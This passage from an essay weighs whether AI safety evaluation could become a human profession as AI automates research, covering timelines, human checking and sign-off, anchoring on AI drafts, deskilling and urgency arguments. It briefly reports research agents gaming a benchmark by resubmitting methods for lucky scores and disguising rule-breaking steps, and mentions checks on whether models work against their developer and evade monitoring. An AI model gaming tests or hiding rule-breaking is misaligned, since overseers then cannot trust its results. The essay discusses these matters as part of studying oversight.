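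| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | More than 20 years into a career |

OpenAI and the institute's experts could both be right, because AI might do machine-learning research well in 2028 and still be worse than a good barrister or headteacher in 2045. The relevant date for AI safety researchers is when AI can do their job, which could be decades before it meets the institute's definition. However, OpenAI's date is a target, and the company judges for itself whether it has met its targets.

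If Kokotajlo is right, a beginner's choice of training hardly matters, because she won't finish in time to use it. So she should choose mainly with the slower forecasts in mind. On OpenAI's timetable, a long doctorate looks risky, especially if it mostly teaches her to run one kind of experiment. Practice in designing tests and finding faults in other people's results would stay useful for longer.

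### Will people be needed to check the results?

Automation doesn't affect every part of the job in the same way.

| Work | Likely effect of better AI |
|---|---|
| Running experiments, writing code, drafting analyses | Each experiment needs far fewer people |
| Choosing questions and inventing tests for new failures | People stay in demand until agents get better at open-ended research |
| Checking results and deciding what they prove | There is much more to check, but AI can do some of the checking |
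| Authorising a release, taking responsibility, testifying | The law can reserve this for people, however good AI becomes |

More output can mean more jobs for checkers, as people often argue, but the effect depends on how much of researchers' time goes to checking. Suppose they spend 90% of their time running experiments and 10% checking them, and AI takes over the running. The field would then need only a tenth as many people for the same number of experiments. It would have to run ten times as many to keep everyone employed, which is quite possible when an agent costs $4 an hour.

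But AI can check work too. The agents in the study of ten failures proposed 1,601 methods. Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to review them, and the monitors flagged 39 for cheating. In most of these cases, the agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In some, they had disguised a step that broke the rules. None of the 39 was among the methods that the researchers reported. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

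The case for keeping people involved is stronger for large judgements than for routine checks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people often judge badly, such as deciding whether good behaviour in a laboratory test will continue once a model is in use. They expect people to make most of these judgements in the early stages of automation. Later, agents would make many of them, and people would act more like a funding body that reads reports and decides what to pay for.

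They argue that mistakes in AI research will be harder to spot than mistakes in human research. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people miss. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three are wrong. If the same model runs all three, and there is a 5% chance of a flaw that would make them all wrong, the risk is at least 5%, which is 50 times higher.

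This argument is theoretical, and it supports the case for a future profession less than it first appears to, because hiring more people won't fix the problem if people judge these questions badly. Bowkis and colleagues want better ways to train agents for such tasks, for example by breaking a hard judgement into parts that people can check. A profession would have to show that its training made people better judges of these questions, which no AI safety credential has yet done.

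For now, demand for human checking is growing. Human work on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September 2026, as the company hired people and moved others from different projects. In November, it signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine, among other things, whether training has encouraged models to work against OpenAI and whether its monitoring would detect this. If all four organisations sent teams of that size, they would provide only eight person-years of work. The growth in OpenAI's own safety work also sped up significantly after the company responded to the Hugging Face breach, so some of it may not last.

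Some work may stay with people because a society wants somebody to hold responsible, and courts and licensing boards can't punish an AI system as they can a person. Illinois, for example, will require a lead auditor to sign each frontier audit. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, but that is the company's own practice, which it could change.

These roles would employ few people, since one person can sign many reports. They could also become a formality. A signatory who has only read an AI-written summary of tests run by AI can accept the blame, but she can't tell a court much about whether the work was sound. To do that, she would need to have run tests herself, and automation is removing the jobs in which people learn how.

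### Do AI drafts narrow what people notice?

Even an experienced safety engineer may do worse work if she starts from an AI draft. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) gives the example of a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI system drafts a list of hazards, mostly mechanical faults and collisions. The engineer checks these carefully but never thinks about a resident with dementia who doesn't understand the robot's warning signal.

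Siddique describes four causes. The AI system's draft defines what counts as a hazard. The engineer spends most of her time checking the listed hazards instead of looking for missing ones. If she thinks of a new one, she doubts herself because it isn't in the draft. Her manager has seen that the draft takes only minutes to produce and gives her less time.

In Siddique's model, these effects multiply. If the AI system finds a share *a* of the hazards and the engineer would find a share *h* on her own, together they find

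*a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × *h*.

The four numbers stand for the four causes, in the same order. With *a* at 65% and *h* at 85%, the result is 68%, so the engineer would have done better without any help. By this formula, the AI system would have to find about 84% of the hazards before starting from its draft did no harm. (The paper prints 74%, which seems to be a slip.)

If the engineer makes her own list first and then asks the AI system what she has missed, Siddique's model gives 90%. But that figure assumes she has her full time. If her time is cut by the same 40%, the result falls to about 67%, no better than starting from the draft. On Siddique's assumptions, then, asking the engineer to go first helps only if her manager leaves her enough time.

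All of this is theoretical. Siddique chose the numbers as plausible illustrations and says nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The closest experiment the paper cites tested 758 consultants, who did 19 percentage points worse with AI help on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. That supports the general worry, but it doesn't show whether safety engineers miss more hazards when they start from an AI draft, or how many more.

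People may also lose a skill over months or years, which Siddique's model doesn't cover. Some evidence of this comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so the drop may have had another cause.

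In AI safety, people never acquiring skills might be a bigger problem than skills fading. Trainees now learn judgement by running small projects and having a mentor find the mistakes. If agents run those projects, employers will have less reason to hire trainees, and those they do hire may never see an experiment go wrong. Mentors could have trainees analyse a result themselves before seeing the AI's analysis, much as reactor operators keep practising for faults that rarely happen. This takes time, and an employer in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

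### Would a profession come too late?

Some people in the field think that planning for 2040 is a distraction. In late 2026, Rodriguez said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety*) that 2027 could be the last year in which most people can make a difference. Rodriguez expects AI companies to hand over AI development to their own models soon, and fears that people could then lose control of those models. If so, the most useful work would be work that gets results quickly, such as testing models, passing state laws and putting pressure on companies.

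Rodriguez uses a calculation from Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety that also funds 80,000 Hours. If only twelve months remain and changing careers takes three, a person has nine useful months, so waiting one month loses more than 10% of them. With the same twelve months, someone who took the usual route through ARENA and MATS, which lasts 10 to 16 months, would have two useful months at best. If the deadline were the end of 2040, waiting one month would lose less than 1% of the useful time.

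This argument depends on the date, and Rodriguez admits there may be more time. Mowshowitz advises people to prepare for upheaval in 2027 but also for reaching 2029 "while things look mostly normal". In the second case, a field that had spent two years only on emergencies would still have too few mentors and no agreed standards.

Some institutions would be useful on either timetable. The nuclear industry opened its inspection body nine months after Three Mile Island. The British consortium could have its code for AI auditors ready by mid-2027, but it is unlikely to register its first auditors before 2029. Rodriguez's argument is a good reason to finish the code first, though it gives little reason to abandon the register.

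Rules made now might matter even more if the fast forecasts are right. When outsiders investigated OpenAI's breach, they could talk to nine of its researchers. If agents did most of the research, fewer people would know why the company had trained a model the way it did, and investigators would depend on whatever records the company had kept. Requiring companies to keep those records would be much easier while people still understood what the records should contain.

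Automation could also weaken safety researchers' ability to restrain AI companies from inside. Rodriguez warns employees of frontier developers that "your voice only matters until AI can do your job". A company that can't replace its safety researchers has a reason to listen when they object to a release. Once it can replace them, they will need protection in law or in their contracts, and they have more power to ask for it before that happens.

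The strongest objection to building institutions is that it takes scarce people away from other work. If METR lent two of its 35 or so staff to an examining body for a year, it would lose about 6% of its capacity at what might be the most important time. But retired accident investigators and staff from exam boards and standards bodies could do much of the work, and few of them would otherwise be evaluating models in 2027. They would still need some time from senior evaluators, because only senior evaluators can judge whether an exam question tests anything that matters.
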